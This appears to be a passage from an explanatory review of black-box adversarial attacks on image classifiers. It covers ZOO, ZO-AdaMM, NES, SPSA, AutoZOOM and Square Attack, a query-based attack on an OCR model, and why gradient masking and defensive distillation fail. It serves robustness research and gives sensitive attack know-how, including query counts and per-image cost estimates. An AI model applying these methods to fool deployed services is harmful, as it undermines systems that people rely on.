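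Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *ZO-AdaMM* (2019), call their method the first to combine adaptive momentum, the family of optimisers that includes ADAM, with zeroth-order optimisation. (The lead author is Xiangyi Chen, not the Pin-Yu Chen of ZOO.) ZOO-ADAM had already done this two years earlier, one coordinate at a time, but without a proof that it converges. ZO-AdaMM probes all d coordinates at once along a random direction u of length 1:

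gradient estimate = (d/μ) · ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) · u

where μ is the probing step. Two queries thus give a rough slope for every coordinate, though a much noisier one than ZOO would get by probing that coordinate alone. The method then updates running averages as ADAM does, with one change from a variant called AMSGrad. It divides by the largest value that the average squared slope has reached so far, so a run of small slopes cannot make the steps grow again. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that smaller values of β₂ than usual worked better in practice, which ties the size of each step more closely to the current estimate.

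Their analysis found a problem with projection. Suppose we minimise −2x₁ − x₂ while the absolute values of x₁ and x₂ add up to at most 1. The best point is (1, 0). From (0.5, 0.5), an optimiser that uses only the signs of the slopes increases both coordinates equally, and projection to the nearest valid point returns it to (0.5, 0.5) every time. ZO-AdaMM avoids this by weighting each coordinate in the projection according to its average squared slope. ZOO doesn't need the weighting because its only constraint is that each pixel stays between 0 and 1, and clipping each pixel separately gives the nearest valid image under any such weighting. An attack that limits the L2 norm of the perturbation could run into the problem.

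ZO-AdaMM's guaranteed convergence rate is about √d times worse than that of the same optimiser with true gradients. The main term of the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so making up a factor of √d takes about d times as many iterations. In the worst case, then, using random directions takes about as many queries in total as estimating the full gradient at every iteration.

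In tests on Inception-v3, ZO-AdaMM did better than the bound might suggest. When 100 images were attacked individually, its loss fell faster than that of plain zeroth-order gradient descent, coordinate descent or sign-based descent. Chen, Liu and colleagues also searched for a single perturbation that would fool the network on 100 images at once. After 40,000 iterations, ZO-AdaMM's perturbation worked on 84% of them, against 74% to 79% for three other methods, and had the smallest squared L2 norm (38.4 against 47.4 to 67.7). The six methods compared did not include ZOO-ADAM, so the experiments don't show how much ZO-AdaMM improves on it. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a review, presents ZO-AdaMM as a prominent example of applying ideas from machine-learning optimisers to black-box problems.

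### Curvature without second differences

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, took up the second-order idea. Pin-Yu Chen is a co-author. In place of ZOO-Newton's curvature they use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's scores are to changes in the image. Their approximation is

F = s·sᵀ + γI

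where s is the list of estimated slopes of the correct label's log-score, I is the identity matrix, and γ = 0.01 keeps F invertible. The attack multiplies the loss gradient by the inverse of F before taking a step. In the direction of s, this divides the gradient by |s|² + γ, and in all directions at right angles to s it divides by γ alone. The attack therefore takes relatively shorter steps in the direction that affects the correct label's score most. For an Inception-v3 image F would have about 72 billion entries, but the formula for its inverse is simple enough that the attack never has to build the matrix.

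The method avoids both of ZOO-Newton's likely difficulties. It estimates F from first differences, so it never divides a rounding error by h². It also uses a single log-score, which is curved even where the logits are linear because it keeps the softmax denominator that cancels out of the margin. When the logits are linear, the full Fisher matrix is exactly the curvature of the negative log-score, although Zhao and colleagues' one-label version is a cruder substitute. Estimating F takes no extra queries, because the scores the attack reads to estimate the loss gradient also give the slopes in s.

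Zhao and colleagues report an average of 523 queries per successful attack on MNIST and 131 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8,300 and 6,500 for ZOO. A first-order attack that also used random directions needed 1,243 and 417, so most of the reduction came from no longer probing pixels one by one, and only part of it from Fisher information. The attacks also had different objectives, since Zhao and colleagues allowed every value to change by up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, whereas ZOO looks for the smallest change that works. The CIFAR-10 limit permits an L2 distance of up to 11, more than 50 times ZOO-ADAM's average for untargeted attacks.

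The white-box tests measure the effect of Fisher information more cleanly, because both attacks had exact gradients. The attack that used Fisher information took an average of 2.12 gradient evaluations on MNIST and 2.06 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.88 and 4.21 for a standard first-order attack.

### Probing as policy optimisation

Two recent papers connect these estimates to policy optimisation, a branch of reinforcement learning. A policy chooses actions at random, receives a reward or cost for each, and changes its probabilities to favour the better ones. In Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, the action is a random image near the current one and the cost is its loss. REINFORCE, a classic policy-optimisation algorithm, then estimates the slopes as the average over random directions u of

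( f(x + μu) − b ) · u / μ

where b, the baseline, can be any number that doesn't depend on u. It has no effect on the average because the directions themselves average to zero, but a good choice makes the estimate less noisy. Setting b = f(x) gives the ordinary one-sided difference.

This suggests two improvements, which Qiu, Xie and colleagues combine in a method called ZoAR. It uses the average of recent losses as the baseline, which is close to the best choice. It also reuses queries from earlier rounds, which reduces noise but adds some bias because the image has changed since then. A better baseline wouldn't help ZOO, because ZOO subtracts the loss at the downward probe from the loss at the upward one, so any baseline cancels.

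On an MNIST network, ZoAR with ZO-AdaMM's update rule needed about 1,100 iterations to reach a first success, compared with 6,530 for standard random-direction estimates. (The paper calls these estimates "Vanilla ZOO", where ZOO means zeroth-order optimisation in general, not the 2017 attack.) R-AdaZO, a newer relative of ADAM, averages the square of the smoothed slope M instead of the square of each raw estimate. Switching to it reduced the counts to 856 for ZoAR and 2,330 for the standard estimates. All four counts are averages over only five runs.

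*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to curvature. It shows that several established estimators, including a random-direction version of ZOO-Newton's three-point formula, correspond to particular choices of baseline. The paper's own method, ZoVH, again uses an averaged baseline and old queries. Before inverting its curvature estimate, ZoVH adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, which makes division by a value near zero less likely. ZOO-Newton's only safeguard against this is its switch to the plain slope.

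In their error bound, the part due to noise in the loss scales as 1/μ⁴, so halving the probing step μ multiplies it by 16. Larger steps also help on piecewise-linear networks. ZOO's closely spaced probes usually fall within one linear piece, whereas averaging over a wider neighbourhood includes the kinks between pieces, so the averaged loss is curved.

Qiu, Hong and colleagues counted the iterations each method needed for a first success in an MNIST attack, averaged over ten runs. Standard random-direction estimates took 1,629, an earlier curvature-based method called HiZOO took 1,045, ZoAR took 538, and ZoVH took 403. ZoAR doesn't use curvature, so better slope estimates account for most of the improvement. Without reusing old queries, ZoVH took 536 iterations, almost the same as ZoAR with reuse.

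## Large images and the number of queries

ZOO would need 2,096 rounds to update every value of an Inception-v3 input image once, even if it updated 128 values per round. Chen and colleagues therefore added three techniques for large images.

### Searching a smaller noise image

The first device limits the changes that the attack can make. Instead of choosing a change for every pixel value, ZOO chooses a small noise image y, enlarges it to full size and adds it to the original photograph x₀. If D is the enlargement, the attacker minimises

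‖D(y)‖² + c · f(x₀ + D(y), t)

over y, while keeping the pixels of x₀ + D(y) between 0 and 1. For Inception-v3, y starts at 32 × 32 × 3. It has 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image and 87 times fewer than the full photograph. The photograph keeps its resolution, and only the noise is coarse. ZOO enlarges y by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest noise values. Nudging one value of y therefore changes a smooth patch about 18 pixels wide.

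Coarse noise can work because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, checked this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by comparing each true gradient with a copy averaged over square tiles, and later used the similarity to build an attack.

The right size for the noise image y is hard to know in advance. A small one may be unable to represent any change that fools the model, while a large one takes a long time to search. The second technique, which Chen and colleagues call a hierarchical attack, starts with a small y and enlarges it in stages. When the loss has almost stopped falling, ZOO scales y up, for example to 64 × 64 × 3. Scaling y up does not change the full-size noise, so the attack keeps its progress and gains finer control.

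The third device, importance sampling, chooses which values to probe. ZOO divides the noise image into an 8 × 8 grid, finds the largest change so far in each region and colour channel, and samples values with probability proportional to that change. It recalculates these probabilities as the attack proceeds. Regions near the main object usually get more probes than the corners. ZOO samples evenly while y is still 32 × 32 × 3, so it searches the whole image before it concentrates on any part.

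### The Inception-v3 experiments

For the untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues took 150 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly. They used only the first device, with 32 × 32 × 3 noise, and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes per image. They fixed c at 10 because searching for the best value would have taken too long. ZOO-ADAM succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, with an average L2 distance of 1.199. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with an average distance of 0.373. The coarse noise probably accounts for part of the gap, and Chen and colleagues expected more iterations to narrow it.

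Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues did not compare ZOO with a transfer attack on Inception-v3, because they considered it impractical to train such a large substitute through queries. An attacker could avoid that training by using a public ImageNet network as the substitute. Yanpei Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that this works well for untargeted attacks but hardly at all for targeted ones.

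The targeted test used a single photograph, the bagel. Chen and colleagues picked it because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and they chose "grand piano" as the target to make the task even harder, since its score was only 0.0006%. They ran ZOO-ADAM for 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes, and enlarged the noise to 64 × 64 × 3 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 × 3 at iteration 10,000. Inception-v3 first labelled the image a grand piano at iteration 15,227, with a score of only a little over 0.6%, just above the bagel's. With κ = 0 that counts as a success, but an application that ignored low-confidence labels would have rejected the image.

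Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time:

| Version of ZOO-ADAM | First success (iteration) | Final L2 distance | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.425 | 11.735 |
| No staged enlargement | none | – | 62.439 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 | 13.216 |
| No reset of ADAM's memory | 15,227 | 3.479 | 12.111 |

The attack succeeded only with staged enlargement. Importance sampling produced the first success 2,176 iterations earlier, and the reset reduced the final distance by only 1.6%. These results come from one image, and ZOO picks its coordinates at random, so the smaller differences might not recur with other images or even in a second run.

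The reset in the last row clears ADAM's running averages when the attack first succeeds. Until then, the image moves away from the original as the margin falls. Once the margin loss reaches zero, the optimiser should mainly move the image back towards the original, but Chen and colleagues saw ADAM keep pushing the bagel's score down and the piano's up. They attribute this to out-of-date averages. On the largest noise image, if values are sampled evenly, a value's last ten slopes would span almost 4,000 rounds, most of them from before the success.

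### From iterations to queries

Chen and colleagues report iterations and minutes but not queries. Each iteration uses 256 queries, so an untargeted attack of 1,500 iterations uses 384,000. The targeted attack runs for 20,000 iterations and uses 5.12 million queries, about 3.9 million of them before it first succeeds.

These numbers matter much more to an attacker who pays for each query than to one with a copy of the model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of Clarifai's services. At that rate the untargeted attack would cost about $920 per image, and the attack on the bagel about $12,300.

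Tu and colleagues counted queries directly and found totals of the same order of magnitude. They ran targeted attacks with random targets on 50 ImageNet photographs. ZOO succeeded on 76% of them, after an average of 2.23 million queries.

Counts for small images vary much more, apparently because researchers stop counting at different points. Tu and colleagues counted up to the first success on CIFAR-10 and got between 10,000 and 25,500 queries, depending on the starting value of c. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues put ZOO at about 510,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, a count that presumably includes the search for c and the refinement after the first success.

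### Grouping pixels

Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of queries by dividing the pixel values at random into groups of eight and estimating one slope per group. They raise all the values in a group, then lower them, and assign the average slope to every member. A full set of slopes takes 196 queries on MNIST instead of 1,568, and 768 on CIFAR-10 instead of 6,144. The attack moves every value a fixed distance in the direction given by the sign of its estimated slope, and repeats this 40 times on MNIST and 10 times on CIFAR-10.

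In untargeted tests, grouping reduced the number of queries per image from over 60,000 to about 8,000. The success rate fell only from 100% to 98.4% on MNIST and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and by up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues also probed along principal components, the patterns in which typical images vary most, but this requires data similar to the training set.

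The average slope of eight random pixels is a poor guide to the slope of any one of them. If the slopes were independent and normally distributed, the average would share a given pixel's sign only about 61% of the time. However, that can be enough to fool a classifier. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry changed every value in 1,000 ImageNet photographs by 0.05. They chose the correct direction for a random 20% of the values and flipped a coin for the rest, so about 60% moved in the correct direction. After this single step, the classifier got more than 60% of the photographs wrong.

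### Probing every pixel at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992, probes all pixel values with each pair of queries, as ZO-AdaMM does:

1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for every pixel value, giving a list v.
2. Query the model at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is the probing step.
3. Estimate all the slopes at once as v · ( f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ) / 2δ.
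4. Average the estimates over several random lists, then update the image.

Each pixel's estimate contains its own slope plus the slopes of all the other pixels with random signs, which average out to zero.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) lead to almost the same procedure. NES draws candidates from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that score well, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains. The image attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues uses a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around the current image and moves only its centre. This amounts to SPSA with Gaussian noise in place of the +1s and −1s. The attack draws the noise in opposite pairs, which makes the estimate less variable.

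For the same number of queries, probing random directions estimates the gradient about as accurately as probing single pixels. With n probes of an image with d values, either estimate typically has a cosine similarity of about √(n/d) with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. One advantage of random directions is that they let the attack change every pixel at every step, which matters when each pixel may change only slightly.

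The difference in loss is also easier to distinguish from rounding error. On the bagel image, rounding error is about as large as the difference between ZOO's two losses. Shifting all 268,203 values by the same 0.0001, each up or down at random, typically makes a difference 518 times as large as ZOO's.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compared SPSA, NES and ZOO-ADAM before choosing SPSA to test defended models. They attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet network with 75% accuracy, on 100 photographs and let each value change by at most 2 grey levels. With 256 slope estimates per step and up to 300 steps, SPSA reduced the network's accuracy to 29% and NES to 30%, but ZOO-ADAM only to 72%. With 8,192 estimates per step, the figures were 0%, 0% and 10%. (The paper's caption calls these attack success rates, but they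 are the accuracies that remained.)

The test put ZOO at a disadvantage because it ran without its techniques for large images. With 256 estimates per step, ZOO could change at most 76,800 pixel values in 300 steps, about half of those in the 224 × 224 colour images that ResNet-50 normally takes. On CIFAR-10, which has small images, all three attacks reduced accuracy to zero with fewer than 32,768 evaluations.

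The NES attack made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen target label to 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues describe this as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than methods such as ZOO. Their attack also has an easier task, because it may change every value in the image by up to 0.05. This allows an L2 distance of up to 26 from the original, whereas the distance for ZOO's altered image of a bagel was 3.4.

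### An attack on text recognition

Probing pixels one by one is even less practical for scanned pages. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that extracts text from page images. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has over 3 million values, so estimating every slope once would take about 6.3 million queries. Sun and colleagues instead probe along four random directions, which takes eight queries whatever the size of the image. A complete attack uses at most 181 queries per page.

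Probing single pixels would probably fail here even with unlimited queries. The attacker sees only text, not scores, and has to calculate a loss from how similar that text is to the original output. Before the model reads the page, the software rounds the image to whole grey levels and compresses it as a JPEG. A tiny change to one pixel would almost always produce the same text, so the estimated slope would be zero. Probing in a random direction changes the whole page, and Sun and colleagues allow a step of up to four grey levels so that the change survives compression.

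Each step needs few queries, but the attack failed in a pilot. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity between the model's new and original output to 0.05 or less, but failed on all nine pages. They also failed to make the model output text of their choice. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, the output fell into a repetitive loop and grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. A larger image doesn't require more queries per step, but it makes the gradient estimate less accurate. With four directions and 3 million values, the estimate's cosine similarity to the gradient of even a smooth loss would be only about 0.001.

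### AutoZOOM

AutoZOOM combines random directions with ZOO's small noise image and uses only two queries per iteration until it first succeeds. The attacker can enlarge the noise by bilinear interpolation, as in ZOO, or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. With an autoencoder, the attack searches over compressed codes, and the half that rebuilds images turns each code into full-size noise. Training the autoencoder requires a separate set of images but no queries to the target.

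Tu and colleagues tested both versions on the same 50 ImageNet photographs as ZOO. AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them, averaging 14,229 queries with interpolation and 13,525 with the autoencoder, compared with 2.23 million for ZOO. AutoZOOM's first successful images had about three times ZOO's distortion per pixel, but this explains little of the difference in queries. AutoZOOM needed about 15,000 queries to get below the same distortion limit, compared with about 2.3 million for ZOO.

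ZOO also used interpolated noise with the same number of values in this test, so most of the saving must come from changing how the attack estimates and follows slopes. AutoZOOM still needs the small noise image on large photographs. When it searched over all the pixel values of an ImageNet image, it did not succeed within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller search space reduced queries by only 35% to 40%.

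### Prior knowledge and bandits

NES estimates the gradient without any prior knowledge of it. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that its estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate, which is optimal under that condition. To use even fewer queries, an attacker therefore has to know something about the gradient in advance, and Ilyas and his colleagues identified two useful regularities.

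The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Successive gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The second is that neighbouring pixels are similar, which ZOO also exploits by using coarse noise. Their attack carries its estimate of the gradient over from step to step, corrects it with new queries, and uses one value for each square tile of pixels. They call it a bandit attack, after the problem of a gambler who has to learn from each result which slot machine to play next.

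In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit and at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and needed an average of 1,735 queries on the rest. The bandit attack failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117. These averages understate the improvement because they exclude failures, so succeeding on harder images raises an attack's average. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged only 703 queries. For the same reason, a version that used only the first regularity averaged slightly more queries than NES overall (1,781), but only 1,214 on the images where NES succeeded.

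### Search without slopes

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating slopes. It tries a change, keeps it if the loss falls and discards it otherwise. Each change alters the pixels in a randomly placed square by roughly the maximum allowed, and the squares start large and shrink over time. Each trial takes one query, and the method has no probing step that could be too small to register. In untargeted attacks on several ImageNet networks, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous L∞ attack.

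Newer attacks on undefended models can succeed with far fewer queries than ZOO. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each value. Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images against ResNet-18 and 99.5% of ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, and its successful attacks averaged 112 and 134 queries respectively. The bandit attack succeeded on 98.0% and 87.1%, with averages of 186 and 252. ZOO could complete only three rounds within 1,000 queries, enough to update 384 values, so a query limit that stops ZOO may do little against newer attacks.

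The number of queries depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. When Javeri and colleagues instead limited the L2 distance to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate fell to 87.8% and its average rose to 466 queries. Even that limit is five times ZOO-ADAM's average distance for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and ZOO uses some of its queries to make the change that small.

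## What gradient masking is and why it is offered as a defence

Most of the attacks described so far depend on a model's gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless for this, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

### Origin of the term

Nicolas Papernot and his co-authors introduced the term "gradient masking" in their 2016 work on substitute models, which appeared at a conference in 2017. They used it for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Making one pixel slightly brighter rarely changes which training image is most similar, so the output usually stays the same and its slope is zero. A larger change can still alter the label, but the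 slope doesn't show which change would do so.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey, applies the term "gradient masking" to training methods that shrink the gradients. One of these, the deep contractive network, adds a penalty for large gradients to the training loss. According to the survey, this makes a network harder to fool but greatly reduces what it can learn. The survey also explains why such defences fail. The network's output barely changes around each training image, so an attacker who computes the gradient there gets values close to zero. But the network still makes wrong predictions a little further away, and the attacker can find them by following the gradients of a substitute model that lacks the defence.

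### Deliberate and accidental masking

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines gradient masking to include both intentional and unintentional effects, and treats gradient obfuscation as a special case. The narrower term comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use it for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it. For example, a step that cleans up images before classification may be meant only to remove the attacker's changes, but may also break the gradient.

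A network can also learn to mask its gradients even if its design doesn't mask them. This sometimes happens in adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. If those examples come from the single-step fast gradient sign method, the network can do well in training without becoming robust, because it only has to change its gradient near each image so that a single step based on that gradient no longer causes a misclassification.

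In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step attacks of 16/255 per value. It classified 71% of ordinary test images correctly, but 88.5% of images altered by the same amount with the fast gradient sign method. An attack that took 25 smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time, reduced its accuracy to zero. Gomes found that in networks with masked gradients, the loss rises sharply right beside the image and then quickly falls again, so a single large step overshoots the rise.

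### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros before the network processes it. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 gives the same row, so the derivative is zero within each level and undefined at the jumps between levels.

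**Stochastic gradients** depend on random values drawn each time the model classifies an image. One defence resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it with zeros at a random position to make it 331 × 331. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a gradient computed for one combination may be misleading for the next.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from very long computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rebuild each image pixel by pixel into a similar but more typical one, then classifies the result. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of every step in the rebuilding. Multiplying 1,000 slopes of 0.9 gives about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for an attacker to use, and multiplying 1,000 slopes of 1.1 gives about 10⁴¹, which is too large.

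A defence can combine these effects. Image quilting, which reconstructs a picture from patches of clean images, is both random and non-differentiable.

### The argument for masking

As a defence against ZOO, the case for masking runs as follows:

1. The strongest white-box attacks find adversarial examples by following gradients.
2. ZOO follows gradients too, although it estimates them from the model's scores.
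3. An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless.
4. Masking a model's gradients should therefore stop both.

Several papers present gradient masking as a defence against white-box attacks. In the paper that introduced ZOO, Chen and colleagues call hiding gradient information during training "one natural defense mechanism". However, they chose the defences they reviewed because each had worked against at least some white-box attacks, and they did not test ZOO on a masked model. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, list masking as one of three main types of countermeasure, reasoning that most attacks use gradient information. The other two are training a model to classify adversarial examples correctly and detecting them before they reach it. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and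 Generation* (2023) also lists masking, but says that it works only against attacks that use gradients, and gives the one-pixel attack as an example of one that does not.

None of these three surveys claims that masking stops ZOO. Gomes even claims that masking does not affect black-box attacks, because they have no access to gradient information. That does not always hold for ZOO, which needs the scores to change when it slightly alters a pixel. A nearest-neighbour classifier that gave one class a score of 1 and the rest 0 would usually return the same scores whether ZOO slightly raised or lowered the pixel's value.

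### Defensive distillation

The standard example of gradient masking is defensive distillation. It adapts a method for compressing networks, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used a softmax with a temperature T:

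F_i = exp(Z_i / T) / (exp(Z₁ / T) + … + exp(Z_K / T))

At high temperatures, the scores move closer together. The defender then follows four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its scores. A badly written 7 might score 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these scores, again at temperature T.
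4. Deploy the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses slopes to choose a small number of pixels and changes each of them a lot. The defence shrank some slopes by a factor of 10³⁰ and reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.37 percentage points.

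The average share of pixels JSMA changed on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness. But JSMA normally stops after changing 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the higher figure may mostly reflect that limit rather than the distance to the adversarial examples.

Their explanation of the result starts from the softmax formula. The slope of each score contains a factor of 1/T, so raising the temperature T reduces the slopes "for fixed values of the logits". They suggested that the trained weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that the idea needed further formal analysis.

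But the network learns during training to make its logits about T times larger, because the softmax divides them by T. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and fox were 2, 1 and 0. To produce the same scores at T = 100, a distilled network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0. At T = 1, the dog's score then falls from 0.24 to exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The fox's score is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The slope of the dog's score is roughly the score itself multiplied by the slope of the gap between the dog and cat logits, so the slope almost vanishes too.

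Carlini and Wagner measured this growth and found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

Larger logits do not by themselves make a network more robust. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so every image keeps its label and the boundaries between classes do not move. If the cat logit was 1 higher than the dog logit, it is now 100 higher, but the slopes of the logits are also 100 times steeper, so the attacker needs the same change to the image as before.

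### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made the first successful attack on the defence. They undid the scaling by dividing the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored usable slopes, and they changed JSMA's rule for choosing pixels. At T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

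A month later, Carlini and Wagner published the attack ZOO is modelled on. Its margin loss uses the logits directly, so the saturated softmax has no effect on it. The attack succeeded every time against networks distilled at T = 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA rapidly became less effective as the temperature rose, as it had in the original tests, where its success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5. The average distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack was unrelated to temperature (correlation −0.05), so raising the temperature had weakened JSMA without moving the adversarial examples further away.

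Scaling alone does not explain all of the results. A version of JSMA that uses logits also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the way it gives equal weight to logit changes that barely affect the scores. But multiplying all the logits by the same number would not change which pixels that version selects, so distillation must also alter the network in some other way. They also could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T. And although they say that distillation added almost no value, their attack's average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.60 for the distilled network, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary one. Distillation may therefore have made that network slightly harder to fool, but by much less than JSMA's failure suggested.

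An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and transferred them to a distilled one. All of them fooled the distilled network when the attack required the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ = 40 on the first network, about twice the margin needed for reliable transfer between two ordinary networks.

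Papernot and McDaniel, two of the creators of defensive distillation, accepted the criticism in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that the defence destroys the gradients that some attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error". They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. To train it, they ran the first network 20 times on each image with random neurons switched off, and gave the added class a higher score when the results disagreed more.

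Papernot and McDaniel found that attacks on this variant worked about equally well whether they used its own gradients or examples transferred from another network. They took this as evidence that the variant does not mask gradients, though they tested only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list the variant under gradient masking, as an improved form of distillation.

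### Hidden slopes and unmoved boundaries

In the argument for masking, "gradients" means both those that a white-box attacker computes and those that ZOO estimates from the model's output scores. A defence can make the computed gradients useless without stopping ZOO from estimating its own. Thermometer encoding, for instance, blocks backpropagation, but the scores can still change when a pixel crosses from one level to the next.

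A defence can hide the gradients from both attackers without removing any adversarial examples. Gomes illustrates this with a data point, an arrow for its gradient and a nearby class boundary. Masking turns the arrow away but leaves the boundary as close as before, whereas in a robust model the boundary lies further from the point. Xu and colleagues, who list masking as a countermeasure, also conclude that it can confuse attackers but cannot eliminate adversarial examples.

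Reducing slopes can make a model robust if they are small everywhere around the image. If the correct class's score leads by 10 and the lead never shrinks by more than 5 per unit of L2 distance, no change smaller than 2 can alter the label. The original case for distillation was partly sound for this reason, since distillation aimed to make the model less sensitive to small changes. But the guarantee requires a limit on the lead's slope throughout the region, measured on the same scale as the lead. A small slope at the starting image doesn't provide that limit, and neither does a saturated softmax.

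### Raising the attacker's cost

A defender can reply that masking is worthwhile if it makes attacks more expensive. The earlier estimate for ZOO on Inception-v3 was about $920 per image, and an attacker already paying that is unlikely to want to pay ten times as much.

Some designers have relied on attacks needing too much computation to be practical. The random resizing paper dismissed an attack covering many more of the random patterns as "computationally impossible", and the PixelDefend paper cited the computation required, along with vanishing gradients, as a reason to rule out attacks on the complete system. Athalye and colleagues broke both defences with methods that needed less computation. For random resizing, they averaged gradients over a sample of the patterns, and for PixelDefend they replaced the gradient of the rebuilding step with an approximation.

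They also reject the reply in principle. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other, they do not count the slower one as more robust. They think a defender should not assume that an attacker will give up before several thousand iterations.

This answer is persuasive about robustness, which concerns how much an image has to change before the model mislabels it. But the number of queries an attack needs can still matter to someone running a service. If the service limits queries, a defence that pushes attacks above that limit does protect it. The defender then has to measure how many queries the most efficient working attack needs, including attacks designed with the defence in mind. With defensive distillation, dividing the logits by T was enough to restore the gradients.

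## What each kind of masking does to ZOO's estimates

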